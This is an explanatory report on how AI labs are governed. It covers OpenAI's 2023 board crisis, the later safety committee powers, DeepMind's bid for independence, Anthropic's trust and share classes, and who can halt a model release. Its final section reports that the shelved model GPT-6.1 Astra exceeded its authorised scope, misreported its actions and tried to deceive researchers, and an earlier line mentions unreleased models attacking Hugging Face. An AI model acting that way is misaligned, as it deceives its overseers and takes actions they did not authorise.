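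According to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026), the three outsiders and Sutskever signed the dismissal on Thursday 16 November and named Murati interim chief executive. The board announced the dismissal on Friday. It wrote that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. It also removed Brockman as a director, and he resigned from the company that evening.

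Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had no warning. He testified that he couldn't get clear answers when he asked directors for specifics, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

On Saturday the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he opposed the idea and that the other directors were much more supportive. Toner has publicly disputed this and also denies arranging the call with Anthropic. The talks were very short, and Sutskever recalled that Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Meanwhile, hundreds of employees posted hearts online in support of Altman.

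By Sunday Murati, the interim chief executive, had moved to rehire Altman, and the directors had replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Over 14 hours that night and the next morning, Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages about getting him back. At about 2.30 a.m. she told him that things looked "very bad", because the directors were convinced of their decision. She hoped Nadella could help undo it.

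Nadella helped by announcing that Microsoft would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI unit. Microsoft also offered to take every OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them. On Monday staff sent the board a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. More than 750 of roughly 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever and Murati, whose name came first.

After Sutskever changed his mind, three of the four remaining directors still supported the dismissal, but they would have controlled little if the employees left. Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to bring Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair and the economist Larry Summers.

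### What the trial added

Much of this detail comes from *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Musk had sought Altman's removal and that the jury ruled for OpenAI on 18 May 2026. Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The jury considered claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, so its verdict doesn't settle whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman. The testimony is still useful because people who had said little for two years had to answer questions under oath.

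The witnesses broadly agree that the directors acted because they no longer trusted Altman. McCauley testified, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Toner described a pattern of behaviour rather than a single act. She learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*).

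It is much less clear that the directors were trying to stop anything dangerous. Murati called her own concerns "completely management related". Shear wrote at the time that the board had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired to investigate, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust rather than concern about product safety or the pace of development. It found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Altman then rejoined the board.

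Safety did matter in one way, because directors can't oversee it if they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them about safety reviews, whatever the latest model can do. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told colleagues that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, testified that no board should accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Sutskever, whose memo covered the episode, admitted in his deposition that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. He had relied on what Murati told him.

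The 2023 crisis is therefore a poor test of whether a board can stop a dangerous model, though a better one of whether a board can remove a popular chief executive at all.

### Why the decision did not hold

Nadella blamed poor execution ("amateur city"). Sutskever also thought the process was rushed and the directors were inexperienced. His memo named people who could confirm its claims, but he knew of no director who had spoken to them. The board also failed to win over Murati, whose support it needed most. She had supplied much of the evidence and was now in charge of the company, but according to Toner she wouldn't tell her own team that her complaints had contributed to the decision. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and didn't realize that her own position could help decide the outcome.

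The directors had a reason to be secretive, since Altman could have organised against them. But preparing properly meant telling more people, which made a leak more likely. If each person who knows of a plan has a 5% chance of leaking it (an invented figure), a plan shared with three people stays secret 86% of the time. With fifteen, enough to include the senior executives, the lawyers and the main investor, the chance falls to 46%. Even without consulting them first, the board could have kept its plan secret until it voted and then published its evidence within the hour. It didn't, and staff who heard no reasons for the decision had little to weigh against their loyalty to Altman.

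Money may also explain why employees wanted Altman back. They were about to sell shares to investors led by Thrive Capital at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Stock worth $1 million at the new price would have been worth about $340,000 at the old one, and possibly nothing if the company collapsed. The sale went ahead a few months after Altman returned.

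That is a strong motive, but it is hard to say how many people it influenced. Sutskever owned equity and testified that he wasn't worried about losing it. He had also expected employees not to feel strongly either way about the dismissal, which suggests the directors knew little about their own staff. The 750 people who signed may not all have made up their minds independently, because once most colleagues have signed, anyone who refuses risks being left at a company with few remaining staff.

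OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft probably mattered most at the end. Microsoft made the employees' threat to leave believable, though it didn't start the revolt, since they had posted hearts in support of Altman before it offered anyone a job. Leaving would normally have meant looking for work and scattering the team. Microsoft offered to keep the team together, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, promised to match people's pay. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to its technology, so it could carry on without OpenAI. Nadella told the jury that if OpenAI had imploded, Microsoft's position in AI would not have disappeared with it.

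None of these explanations is sufficient alone, and one case can't cleanly separate them, but they suggest different precautions. A board worried about execution should have an outside investigator test the evidence before it votes, and should line up a successor who has agreed to defend the decision to the staff. If equity is the problem, the directors could promise to let a pending share sale go ahead. Dependence on an investor is the hardest to fix in a crisis because the remedy is a contract signed years earlier, such as one barring the investor from hiring the company's staff in bulk.

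The attempt was supposed to strengthen the board but may have weakened it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified that the replacement directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety. OpenAI told her in late 2024 that it was dissolving her team, and she left.

### OpenAI's new structure

Before the 2025 restructuring, OpenAI had planned to make its business fully independent of the nonprofit, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed it to keep the nonprofit in control. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) sets out their conditions, and the California Attorney General's signed memorandum with OpenAI (2025) covers them at greater length.

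| Power | Who holds it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint and remove the Group's directors | Foundation board | Nearly all the same people sit on both boards |
| Require safeguards or halt a release | Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | It depends on managers for most of its information |
| Block a sale of the company or a change to its mission | Foundation board | The same board may also consent |
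| Review major changes in control or mission | California attorney general, with 21 days' notice | No automatic veto |

The Foundation's power comes from a special class of shares, Class N. While the Foundation holds them, the Group needs its written approval to create any other stock that votes on directors. Founders and charities ordinarily lose control of a company when it sells new voting shares to pay for growth, and this rule protects the Foundation from that. The Foundation may give up its Class N shares voluntarily, though, and its directors, who would make that decision, choose their own successors without a vote by shareholders or any outside body. Anthropic, by contrast, has given an outside trust the power to choose most of its directors.

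OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, before the restructuring, with Altman as a member. Four months later, it announced that the committee would become independent under Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. D'Angelo, the only director who voted to dismiss Altman and kept his seat, was also a member. The California memorandum gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even if the model passes every threshold in the company's own safety framework, so managers can't answer its objections simply by pointing to a passed test.

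The committee's power over models that OpenAI doesn't release is less certain. The memorandum gives the committee oversight of model development, but the only drastic step it specifies is halting a release. If the committee tried to stop a training run, it and the managers could disagree about whether its approval right covers that. Unreleased models have already attacked Hugging Face, so a worried director should want this gap closed in writing more than any other.

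The attorneys general also gave themselves some ways to check compliance. Senior managers of the Group must be available to meet California's office every quarter, and the office can hire experts to review a major transaction at the Foundation's expense. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on their duty to the mission, which the Group's own compliance chief helps provide even though the training is meant to keep directors independent of the Group. If OpenAI breaks the agreement, California's attorney general can go to court in San Francisco. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had helped organise opposition to the restructuring, still counted the mission-only rule and the committee's power to halt releases as "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

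This structure gives directors a better legal position than the 2023 board had. It also gives them a narrower tool than dismissal, since they can halt one release without replacing the chief executive. It doesn't stop employees from leaving or Microsoft from hiring them. The financial pressure has also grown. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer put the Foundation's stake in the business at about $200 billion. If dismissing Altman cut the company's value by a tenth, the Foundation's stake would lose $20 billion. Its directors would find that loss hard to ignore, even though the rule on safety decisions requires them to.

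### Whether anyone has used the new powers

No public record up to early December 2026 shows the committee halting a release or the Foundation removing a director against management's wishes. The committee does review models, and it looked at the safety tests of o1, an early reasoning model, before its launch in 2024. Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Fortune (2025), that the committee's concerns ranged from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health. He also declined to say whether it had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

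The delays of 2026 were the obvious occasions for the committee to act. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, reports that the committee has the final say on releases such as GPT-6 Astra, so it presumably approved Astra. But OpenAI didn't mention the committee when it explained why it had held parts of Astra back and then judged it ready. Kolter made no public comment on the summer's security incidents. When OpenAI shelved a later model in September, its managers again gave the reasons.

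A veto can work without being used if managers hold back models they expect the committee to refuse. Outsiders can't tell this apart from a committee that approves whatever reaches it. When the restructuring went through, Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence of it ever imposing its values on the business. He overlooks the nonprofit's attempt to do so in November 2023, though the outcome rather supports him. The committee could easily answer such doubts by publishing each year how many releases it had reviewed and how many it had delayed or changed.

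Of the Foundation's powers, only its power over appointments has a visible record, and that record includes both bankers and an alignment researcher. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY joined the boards in July 2026, ahead of a possible stock market listing in 2027. In September the Foundation chose Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. The attorneys general had given it until late October to have a second director who didn't also sit on the Group's board, and Christiano's appointment met that condition about seven weeks early.

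If OpenAI had only wanted to meet a legal minimum, it could have found a far more comfortable candidate than Christiano. In the statement quoted in Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), he wrote that rapid progress could lead to an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", and that the industry, OpenAI included, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it rose to the occasion. He also sits on the safety committee, where he can ask for test results and put objections on record. He has one vote there, so he would have to persuade his colleagues before he could halt a release. He remains a senior adviser at CAISI, the government's testing body, and the OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself there from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.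 That avoids a conflict of interest, but it also takes one of the government's best-qualified people off its evaluations.

### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

DeepMind's founders wanted something like the legal independence that OpenAI's nonprofit board already had, and spent years seeking it from Google, which owned and funded the lab. Google bought the London laboratory in 2014 for a reported £400 million. According to a 2019 article in *1843*, The Economist's magazine, the two companies had signed an agreement before the sale that would give an ethics board control of any artificial general intelligence. Neither company disclosed who sat on this board, and there is no public evidence that it ever overruled Google.

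The founders then looked for a stronger arrangement. Business Insider reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had told staff at a 2017 retreat in Scotland that they planned to separate from Google and become a "global interest company". The founders thought no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. The Wall Street Journal described one of the ideas as a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use. Google called off the negotiations. DeepMind told its staff in April 2021, and the Journal reported the news in May.

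Google has never fully explained why, but DeepMind's accounts suggest part of the answer. In 2019 DeepMind lost £477 million, and its parent wrote off £1.1 billion of its debt. A laboratory that dependent on its parent can't easily threaten to leave, and Google had little reason to keep funding research that it might lose the right to use. The founders had the most bargaining power before they sold the company, when they could still refuse. Anyone negotiating a similar sale today should insist on seeing the final governance documents before signing, because a promise to work them out later is worth little once the buyer owns the shares.

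DeepMind got internal review instead. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told staff in 2021 that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee its work, according to the Journal. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, and made the combined unit responsible for the Gemini models, which tied the lab to Google's main products and made separation even less likely. By 2025 Google DeepMind had a Responsibility and Safety Council to review its projects and an AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, to study the most extreme risks.

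All of these bodies answer to Google's management, and the newer AGI Futures Council can only recommend. Alphabet's full board could dismiss Sundar Pichai or order him to hold back a model. But Alphabet is an ordinary for-profit corporation and doesn't have OpenAI's rule against weighing shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions. Page and Brin hold a majority of the shareholder votes, so they could replace any director who tried to dismiss Pichai or hold back a model. In practice, a worried researcher at Google DeepMind would have to persuade Pichai or the two founders.

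## Letting an outside trust choose the directors: Anthropic

Anthropic's founders built some independence from investors into the company's shares while they still controlled it, whereas DeepMind's founders were still negotiating for independence years after selling their company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five people with no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. A chief executive who rushes out a dangerous model therefore answers to a board that investors mostly didn't choose. How much the trustees could achieve in a dispute depends on the detailed terms, some of which changed when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026.

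### Who the trustees are

In October 2026 the trust had four members and one empty seat, according to Lichtenberg. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to help lead GiveWell, which evaluates charities. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, joined in the summer (Anthropic, 2026). The newest member, the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on national security. Kahn (2026) reported his appointment in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* five days before Anthropic filed for its listing.

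Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The founders helped to pick the first five. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, said this could either preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). He called the whole arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

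Only Shah remains of the original five trustees. Jason Matheny, who runs the research organisation RAND, and Paul Christiano, now a director of the OpenAI Foundation, left first. Two more founding trustees left in January 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. Cuéllar had left by October. At least nine people have held the five seats in little more than three years, which is high turnover for a body meant to take a long-term view.

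Unlike a normal trust, which holds property for named people, this one serves the purpose set out in the company's charter. It has no beneficiaries who could sue a trustee for neglecting that purpose, so the trust agreement lets the company enforce the trust's terms, along with groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough, as the designers explained in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The company and these stockholders therefore have the clearest right to take a trustee to court, even though the trust is meant to be independent of them.

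### What one share can do

The trust's power comes from a single Class T share. The table shows how that share fits with Anthropic's other classes of stock, as Anthropic describes them in its share prospectus.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share on general matters, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
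| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of three directors | No |
| T (one share) | The trust | Electing and removing four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. They can give advice, but they can't dismiss the chief executive or order a manager to delay a model. The trust can stop company decisions, as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says, but only through the directors.

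Suppose the managers want to launch a model and the directors support them, but the trustees think the launch is reckless. To stop it, the trustees would have to find new directors willing to oppose management, remove the old ones, appoint the replacements and wait for the new board to meet and vote. All this must happen before the launch, and the managers set the launch date. A board can overrule its managers on almost anything, but only if it knows about the decision. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires managers to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

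The trustees come closest to having a direct vote under Anthropic's safety policy, which requires their approval of some Risk Reports. But the board can rewrite that policy without their consent.

### A majority that lasted 38 days

The designers planned to hand over board seats gradually. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic said that the trust would be able to elect a majority of the board by 2027. The trustees first appointed a director in 2024, choosing Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed in 2025, and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, in early 2026. On 14 April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and its appointees then held four of the seven seats.

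Kreps left the board on 22 May, 38 days later, presumably because of a conflict of interest. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the investor Yasmin Razavi. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest in it. Because the trustees left the seat empty, Dario Amodei, the chief executive they were supposed to check, had the casting vote on most matters.

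The seat was still empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus five months later. By then the company had launched Fable 5, declined to follow OpenAI's pause in August, and drawn up a new class of share that gave its founders half the votes. The trust's three directors may have agreed with all of these decisions, but if they had wanted to stop one, they would have lacked the vote of the fourth director the trust was entitled to appoint.

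### The founders' half of the votes

In September The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to approve the founders' special shares. The founders needed them because they owned little of the company. Dario Amodei's stake was about 2%, one of the smallest for a founder-CEO taking a company public in recent decades, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

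The result is the Class F share. Its votes belong to a company whose members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that Mann, whom Anthropic still calls a co-founder, is not a member. The members decide by majority, so any four of the seven can cast 50.1% of the votes. If they can't form a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the public decides. The share disappears once the group has included fewer than three of the seven for 90 days.

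A founder can give away 98% of their stock and keep a say in general votes. At the time of the filing, each founder owned about 240 million Class A shares, out of roughly 17 billion shares of all kinds. If only three founders were left and each had kept 2% of their stock, two of them could control general votes while together owning less than 0.1% of the company.

Founders of technology companies often keep control like this. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of stock. Anthropic is unusual because its founders' voting majority doesn't let them choose most of the board. A controlling shareholder can normally replace all the directors at the next election, but Anthropic's founders can replace only three.

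As Lichtenberg reported, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the votes of Class A stockholders will generally make no difference. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private share sale held alongside it. The stock closed its second day at $88.91, 7% above the offer price, so investors evidently accepted having little say.

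Google bought about $10 billion of stock and Broadcom about $1 billion. Both also supply computing power that Anthropic uses to train its models, and the share classes don't limit the leverage this gives them. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board in 2023 either, but it still helped reverse the board's decision to fire Sam Altman.

### Whether founders and employees can overrule the trust

Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders will largely run Anthropic through their Class F share and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. The second claim probably refers to a rule about one of the trust's four directors. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), one of the four seats is "designated". If the trustees appoint someone to that seat, or remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the change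 and put it to a vote of employees.

One seat sounds minor, but the numbers on the board make it decisive:

| Seats | Who controls them |
|---|---|
| 3 | The trust alone |
| 1 | The trust, unless the nominating committee objects and employees side with it |
| 3 | The founders |

Suppose the designated director adopts management's view of a risky launch. If the trustees try to replace this director, the committee objects, and the employees vote to keep the incumbent, management has four of the board's seven votes, even though the trust formally chose a majority of the directors. If the employees instead reject a new appointee, the seat stays empty and the board may be tied at three votes each. If the chief executive still has a casting vote after the listing, management would also win most ties.

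Mowshowitz is therefore right about a close fight over a single decision, if the fourth director sides with management or the seat is empty. The founders and employees can't use the rule to remove the trust's other three directors, and they can't fill the designated seat with someone the trustees didn't choose.

A founder also has a role in starting the process. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company" and don't require it to have an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a founder, on the committee, which can challenge the trust.

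The employees' vote could help the trust too. Many of Anthropic's staff are worried about its unreleased models, and they might well back a cautious director against the founders. But most of them presumably own stock, and the trustees may not. If a boardroom fight cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, an employee with $5 million in shares would lose $500,000, while a trustee with no shares would lose nothing. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive against the directors and threatened to resign. Anthropic's staff could use their formal vote instead in a similar dispute.

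### Who could abolish the trust

The trustees and the company can change the trust's terms by agreement. As a failsafe, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The designers set the required supermajority to rise as the trust gained seats, because they saw the trust as an experiment that might need early changes.

Press reports before the listing put the final threshold at 85%. If the listed company kept that figure and counts votes as it does on general matters, the founders' 50.1% would leave them 34.9 points short. They would have to find those points among the 49.9 that belong to Class A:

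34.9 ÷ 49.9 ≈ 70%

So the founders would need about 70% of the Class A votes, including their own. If the rule counts all shares rather than only those voted, and three quarters of the Class A shares are voted, the founders would need 93% of those. Everyone else together has 49.9%, so no group of investors could abolish the trust while a majority of the founders defended it.

If the threshold counts ownership instead of votes, the founders could not block an 85% majority alone. The seven founders, with 240 million shares each, own about a tenth of the company between them, and that proportion will shrink as they give away the 80% of their equity that each has pledged. It would rise somewhat if shares without votes were excluded, as Anthropic has said it would do for Amazon's and Google's. The wording of the threshold therefore determines whether the founders can protect the trust themselves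 or must depend on other shareholders to do it.

Abolishing the trust through the company's charter is harder. Before the listing, the charter had a procedure for turning Class T stock into ordinary shares, but loops found that the procedure required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several classes of stock. Stockholders who wanted to act against the trustees' wishes would have to use the trust agreement. In early October that agreement was still secret, as was a "Voting Agreement" that might bind the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. loops called on Anthropic to publish both, since it's hard to rely on a safeguard without knowing how somebody could remove it.

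Once the founders go and Class F lapses, nobody has a built-in half of the votes, and the trust still elects most of the board. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The board will also split into three groups with three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats will come up for election each year, which slows a hostile takeover. But an 85% vote to end the trust would no longer need the founders' support. The trust would survive such a vote only if holders of more than 15% of the votes opposed ending it or didn't vote.

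Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share passing to somebody with no commitment to the mission. KSL reports that the directors would still have to follow provisions tied to the company's public benefit purpose. Those provisions would give reluctant directors a reason to refuse a reckless owner, though a director chosen by that owner might not want to refuse.

### What the trustees have done with their power

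The trust's appointments are the clearest evidence that it has any effect, but investors might have chosen Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan anyway, since all three are experienced executives typical of large company boards. Anthropic said Narasimhan had overseen the approval of more than 35 new medicines, which is relevant experience for judging whether a product is ready. He and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, so directors from outside the founders' group at least oversee safety.

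The trustees have been slower to fill vacancies. They took about a year to appoint their first director after Anthropic created the Class T stock in 2023, and they did not promptly replace Matheny or Christiano when they left. Kreps's seat was then empty for at least five months of 2026, an unusually dangerous year.

Before the listing, the charter required the company to warn the trust of certain steps, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares. loops supposes that the aim was to let the trust's directors block a step the trustees disliked. The warning is useful only if those directors have enough votes to block the step, and they did not have them between May and October.

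The one report of the trustees influencing a model comes from the Financial Times, which said they encouraged Anthropic to limit the release of Claude Mythos Preview. If so, they helped bring about the most substantial restriction the company had placed on a finished model. But any adviser can offer encouragement, and Anthropic had its own strong reasons to keep a powerful hacking tool away from the public. Showing that the trustees changed the decision would require evidence that managers had planned a wider release until the trustees spoke up.

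There is no public record of the trustees removing a director or forcing a decision on an unwilling chief executive. As with the OpenAI safety committee's unused veto, outsiders can't tell whether the possibility alone makes managers more careful.

### Too weak, or too strong

Critics from the AI safety movement have long suspected that the trust is powerless. They first argued that stockholders can override it under terms that outsiders can't read. The listing partly answers this, because investors would now almost certainly need the founders' help if the override threshold counts votes. But that doesn't help if the founders themselves are in a hurry, which is the case that worries these critics most. The trustees would then face three founder-controlled seats, a possible employee vote on a fourth, and a calendar set by management.

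Some lawyers worry instead that an outside body like this could have too much power. The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried objects to "mission guardians", people with power to protect a company's mission whom its owners can't easily remove. His example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000 while leaving its social mission to an independent board. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, and seven US states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever. Fried told Fortune (2026) that the guardians "could do whatever they wanted, no matter how much damage it would inflict". He thinks OpenAI's structure before 2025 was the same mistake.

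The objection has some force against Anthropic, whose trustees choose their own successors and lose nothing if the shares collapse. It is weaker than in Unilever's case because Anthropic's trustees can't make business decisions themselves and a large enough majority can change the trust. The investors also knew the terms. Fried is concerned with harm to a company's owners, but a guardian of AI safety exists partly to prevent harm to people who own nothing in the company, and a trust couldn't do that if it could never cost shareholders money.

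Roberto Tallarita, another law professor, argued after OpenAI's crisis in 2023 that unusual governance can't by itself neutralise the profit motive, because a company still needs capital and talented staff who expect to be paid in equity. He discussed Anthropic's prospectus with Frazier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10*. A listing strengthens his point because staff can see within seconds what a boardroom fight does to the share price, and a guardian willing to lower it has to expect their anger as well as the investors'. Trustees without equity don't face that financial pressure themselves, but that alone doesn't give them a motive to work hard on safety.

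The trust's designers wanted directors to have someone to answer to at "key junctures", when a choice would have consequences far beyond Anthropic. They never claimed that it would settle everyday decisions. Normally, only stockholders can vote out or sue the directors of a public benefit corporation, but the trust changes who can vote them out. On this view, it has done its job if Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan know that they won't lose their seats for costing investors money. The founders' half of the votes serves the same purpose as long as the founders stay committed to the mission. The prospectus calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", but investors and everyone else have to accept that without proof.

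Of the trust's weaknesses, the designers' case accounts least well for its limited expertise in AI safety. The prospectus describes the trust as a body with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Matheny and Christiano gave it expertise in AI safety, but none of the four trustees in October had made a career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz calls it a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trust's three directors did not come from the field either. They can hire experts and question managers closely, but a board that relies on managers to explain a strange test result will find it hard to tell when the explanation is wrong.

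The trustees could address this without asking the founders or waiting for a new charter. At the end of October, they had one empty seat on the trust and one on Anthropic's board. They could fill both with people who know how to read a model's safety tests. If the board seat is the designated one, though, the nominating committee could put that appointment to an employee vote.

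## Giving a safety team power over releases

The staff who test a model usually learn that it is dangerous before trustees and directors do. What they can do next depends on their authority. They may be able to test the model and report the results, or to advise the people who decide whether to release it. With more power, they could delay a launch until someone fixes a problem, or veto it even if the chief executive wants to go ahead.

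Managers can get around all of these. Testers who receive a model three days before launch won't find much. Leaders can listen to advice and reject it. A power to delay does little if a product manager can declare the problem fixed. Even a veto fails if someone can decide that a particular launch doesn't need approval. In 2024 The New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from the safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it. The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo at the Musk trial was also about whether the model needed a review.

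### From a test result to a signature

At OpenAI, employees run the tests, with some help from outsiders. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, covers alignment tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, a safety lab. The results on dangerous capabilities go to the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI describes as a cross-functional group of company leaders. The group recommends safeguards, but according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, its guidance goes to "OpenAI Leadership for final decisions", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive picks. The group can therefore only advise, and its members are part of the management whose plans they review.

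Two rules from the summer of 2026 go further. Under one, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause a training run or test if they can't quickly rule out a serious alarm. The other, described in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, is "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". Both rules can delay work. The overview doesn't name anyone who can lift the block, so it is hard to tell whether the second could ever work as a veto.

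At Anthropic, the Frontier Red Team tests for dangerous capabilities, and an Alignment Stress-Testing team looks for flaws in the company's own safety arguments. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then approve the Risk Report. Jared Kaplan, one of the seven founders who control the Class F share, became Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. A founder with his own vote in that group is harder to push aside than a hired compliance chief, but he is also less of an outsider and has a very large stake in the company's success.

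Google DeepMind's technical reports on its Gemini models describe "assurance evaluations", which are run by a group outside the model's development team. The group keeps the test questions secret from the developers so that they can't train the model to pass. The Launch Review forum decides whether to release the model.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the model | Staff and some outsiders | Staff and some outsiders | A group outside the development team, among others |
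| Reviews the results | Safety Advisory Group | Responsible Scaling Officer | Launch Review forum |
| Decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and the Trust | Launch Review forum |
| Can overrule the decision | Board, including its safety committee | Board | Google's senior management |

A tester who loses the argument over a release has few ways to appeal. OpenAI's framework lets employees report suspected violations, and Anthropic's policy has promised staff an anonymous way to do the same. But if leaders follow the procedure and still make a bad decision, there is no violation to report. The tester would have to persuade a director to reopen the decision, probably within days.

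### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and planned to release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the launch, and the company confirmed it the same day. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

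Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports the reasons given by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do and one of whether it truthfully reported its actions. It would go beyond a task without asking for further directions.

*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays the Journal's report that the cancelled model was expected to be a major improvement, above all at handling tasks without human help. The Journal also reported that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

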